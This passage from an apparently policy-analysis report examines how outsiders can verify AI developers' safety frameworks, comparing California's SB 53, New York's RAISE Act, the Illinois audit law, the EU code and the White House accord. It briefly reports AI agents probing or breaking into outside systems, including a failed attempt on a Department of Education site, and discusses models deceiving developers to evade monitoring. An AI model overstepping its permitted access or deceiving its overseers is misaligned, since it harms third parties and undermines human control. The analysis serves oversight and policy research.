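The pause is dated from September 20 to October 1, but OpenAI stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An outsider would want to know when OpenAI made that decision, because other runs might have continued with the same weakness in the meantime. OpenAI promised to stay paused until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The public could see that work resumed, but would need the test results to know whether OpenAI had met those conditions.

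It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. After the July incident, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Both pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept delays after an incident, but they show little about whether an engineer could have stopped the same work beforehand.

People outside a company can sometimes supply missing evidence. On the day it disclosed the September incident, OpenAI said it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, which OpenAI had not confirmed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The department found no evidence of impact on its website,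 which is consistent with Transluce's report because a failed attack may have no impact. The site's access logs could help show whether the attempt took place.

### What an incident or a quiet year proves

An incident is weak evidence that someone broke the rules, and a year without one is weak evidence that everyone followed them. To illustrate this with the imaginary developer's 420 requests, suppose a reviewed request leads to a visible incident once in 1,000 times, and an unreviewed request once in 200.

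| | Chance of a quiet year | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review all 420 requests | 66% | 34% |
| Staff skip 21 reviews | 60% | 40% |

Skipping 5% of the reviews barely changes either figure, so an outsider who knows only whether there was an incident learns very little about compliance. A year with no known incidents is even less informative if the company isn't looking for them. In June 2026, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it knew of no break-ins by its models during tests, although at least one had already happened.

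An incident gives an investigator a specific safeguard and date to ask about. An outsider can ask OpenAI for the June 27 alert, the instructions the on-call team had that day, and the message advising that the test could continue, rather than asking whether its staff generally respond well to alerts.

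## What laws and government agreements require

OpenAI can refuse a journalist's request for the June 27 alert far more easily than a subpoena from a state attorney general. Some governments also require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents.

### Four legal regimes compared

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

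The statutes are available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table compares the rules for the largest developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
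| What to publish | A framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with a framework "in detail" | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Changes to the framework | New text and reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Under the code, a change log with version number, date and reasons |
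| Who can demand evidence | The attorney general, by subpoena | The Department of Financial Services can write rules requiring more reports | The auditor; the state can request the audit report | The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside compliance audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the code calls for outside tests of models, with exceptions |
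| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three states apply their framework rules to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with over 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used over 10^25 operations, and it has no revenue threshold.

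In all three states, a developer that deploys a new model must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. But "deploy" means giving the model to someone outside the company, so a model that only employees use does not require a public report. The developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

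The states give developers 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks, a weaker rule than Anthropic's own promise to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect. A developer could apply a rewritten framework for almost a month while outsiders still judged the developer by the old one. None of the three states requires developers to number versions or keep old ones online, although each requires them to keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years.

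The penalties also differ. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $1 million per violation in California (0.005% of revenue) and $600 million in the EU. California's legislators cut their maximum from $10 million late in the legislative process.

### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

Before SB 53, a developer that broke its framework mainly risked embarrassment. The law requires a large developer to write, publish, and "comply with" a framework. If it does not, the attorney general can sue for a penalty that depends on how serious the violation was.

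If the imaginary developer from earlier had put its rule on access requests in its framework, its three missed reviews and six late ones could count as nine violations, with a maximum penalty of $9 million. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a court might instead treat them all as one violation.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company has followed its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who announced full compliance without checking could struggle to show that the statement was reasonable, so companies have a reason to audit themselves before making such claims.

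The company still decides most of what it can be punished for. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It does not specify who does the review, whether a human has to approve the decision, or how much use counts as extensive. If a framework names an officer and a deadline, the attorney general can prove a breach by comparing the deadline with the date of the review, but may be unable to prove one if the framework only promises a review "as appropriate".

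The penalty for breaking a safety framework doesn't cover a developer's other documents, and several of them may look like frameworks. OpenAI's rules are spread over at least three documents. Before alleging a breach, an outsider has to establish which of them the company is legally bound to follow, and detailed internal instructions may not be legally binding.

Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could therefore argue for its own reading of an ambiguous sentence it wrote. SB 53 also lets a company withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, provided it publishes the new text and a justification by the deadline.

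### Choices California has not settled

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), identifies several choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one who joined Anthropic and one who joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

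Ziosi and colleagues write that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill.

If frameworks are too vague to compare, the evidence will be poor. That is a good reason to require more detail, at least about who approves a model and what they must read before approving it.

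California has no easy way to impose such a rule. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general write regulations, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The first recommendations, due by January 1, 2027, concern which models and companies the law should cover.

New York is better placed. The final amendments to the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, give the Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use this power to define "in detail", but Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* says it currently lacks the necessary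 expertise and will have to hire.

### Incidents and employees

The states' definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers three kinds of event that involve actual harm:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage

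The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Most incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 would be reportable only under the rule on deception, if at all. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, they mostly believed that the targets were part of an exercise, so they were probably not deceiving Anthropic. A skipped human approval would be reportable only if it led to one of the listed events. The EU's code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days.

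New York's 72-hour reporting period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. This would make it harder for a company to delay its report by taking weeks to classify an alert. California's 15-day period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began. Both states keep individual reports confidential. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give legislators a yearly summary without company names.

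SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems. Because a company violates the law when it doesn't follow its framework, an employee who tells the attorney general that colleagues skipped a required approval can be protected even if nobody was in danger. If the employee later shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

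SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections late in the process. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the employee or the problem, so it would not by itself protect someone who spoke to METR or a journalist.

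SB 53 also requires large developers to offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and to update them every month on the investigation. OpenAI's published policy sets no such schedule for safety concerns.

New York's act has no whistleblower section. Illinois goes further than California. It also bans retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation in good faith, and the ban does not specify whom the employee may tell.

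### What the European Union can demand

A developer whose framework promises little can comply with American state laws by keeping those few promises. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their frameworks say, so a company could keep every promise it made and still break EU law because its safeguards were inadequate.

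The European Commission can demand documents, request access to the source code, and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers would allow both a compliance review and an adequacy review, which no American state official can currently order under the three state laws.

Developers that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each covered model, while the public may get only summaries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still follow the Act and find another way to show that it does. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its powers against a frontier developer since it became able to impose fines in August 2026.

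### The audit that Illinois requires

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's main section, which includes the duty to follow its own framework.

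The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may forbid copying. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor must report on whether the company "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of those controls have real authority. The auditor must also describe the method and the information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor examined a sample of approvals or only organisation charts.

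The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This is a big improvement on Anthropic's voluntary yearly review, which can stay private. But the law sets no minimum sample and no deadline for finishing the audit. It also lets the auditor decide how many reviews a company can miss and still be in substantial compliance. An auditor could reasonably pass the imaginary developer, which reviewed 97.9% of its requests on time, even if one of the three missed reviews concerned its most capable model.

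### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control, and Stan lists the deadlines the White House announced on December 3.

| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
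| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The external audit is in one way more ambitious than the Illinois audit, because it covers whether controls work and not just whether the company followed its procedures. But the accord does not define the auditor's qualifications or independence. Each company sets its own minimum standards, and the audit has no set completion date. The December commitments also do not include publishing the findings. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 30 for a narrow review that is never made public.

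The commitment on board committees is even weaker. A company that holds no meeting by the end of January could reply that it had committed only to aim for one.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Still, a company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments could violate SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Outsiders can make such claims easier to check by asking each company in January for its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the date of the contract.

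### Investigations so far

California has taken the most formal action. In late September 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta sought more details through the subpoena about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Duball also mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

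A court can enforce a subpoena, which makes it much stronger than the letters members of Congress sent to Anthropic about its own incidents. But the public does not automatically see what the company hands over.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

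A court has yet to rule on these allegations. It is also unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53, since a state can bring nuisance and deception claims without it. If the suit doesn't rely on SB 53, it may show little about whether a framework is enforceable. It could still produce valuable evidence about human oversight, because each side can usually demand documents and testimony from the other before a trial. Those documents could include the June 27 alert and the advice to let the test continue.

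No penalties under SB 53 were publicly known by early December 2026. New York and Illinois could not yet impose penalties because their laws had not taken effect.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

Schwab cites the Boeing 737 MAX in support of compulsory audits. American regulators had let Boeing's employees do more and more of the work of certifying its aircraft. Commercial pressure contributed to poor scrutiny of a flawed control system, and 346 people died in two crashes. The comparison suits AI developers because their staff also judge products that their employer wants to release.

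Requiring an outside auditor does not always solve the problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before Enron's fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI auditing, cites Andersen's later collapse as evidence that auditors have a lot to lose. Schwab argues that Andersen's consulting work for Enron had biased it. Both are right, but the prospect of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. The Illinois ban on financial interests might not prevent such bias, since it explicitly allows paid audits and does not mention consulting.

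Cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit able to find gaps between policy and practice would cost $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. A bigger problem is that the maximum penalty in Illinois for skipping a first audit is also $1 million, so a developer might save almost nothing by complying, although a second violation could cost it three times as much.

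A shortage of auditors is a more serious concern. One draft of SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law dropped the audit requirement. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two laws that California has since passed to develop the profession. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 1, 2027, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

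Illinois will require audits a year before California's register opens. The gap seems manageable for compliance audits, because few companies are large enough to need one and ordinary auditors already know how to trace approvals through records. Finding people who can judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate will be much harder.

Distinguishing compliance audits from adequacy reviews also helps with the worry about setting standards too early. The Transparency Coalition describes the US government's voluntary 2023 AI risk framework as the only generally recognised one, and it is already being revised. Auditors don't need such standards to check approvals, so states could require compliance audits now and make adequacy reviews compulsory once better standards exist. In the meantime, a developer with a weak framework would pass.

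Schwab would not wait for those standards. If states went ahead without them, publishing each reviewer's full reasoning, as far as confidentiality allowed, would make lenient reviewers easier to spot.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory verification, embedded auditors and emergency shutdowns by November 16, according to Moses. On December 7, legislators introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB*, provided that legislators fix its technical problems. The federal government could instead weaken SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. Moses notes that a US Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.
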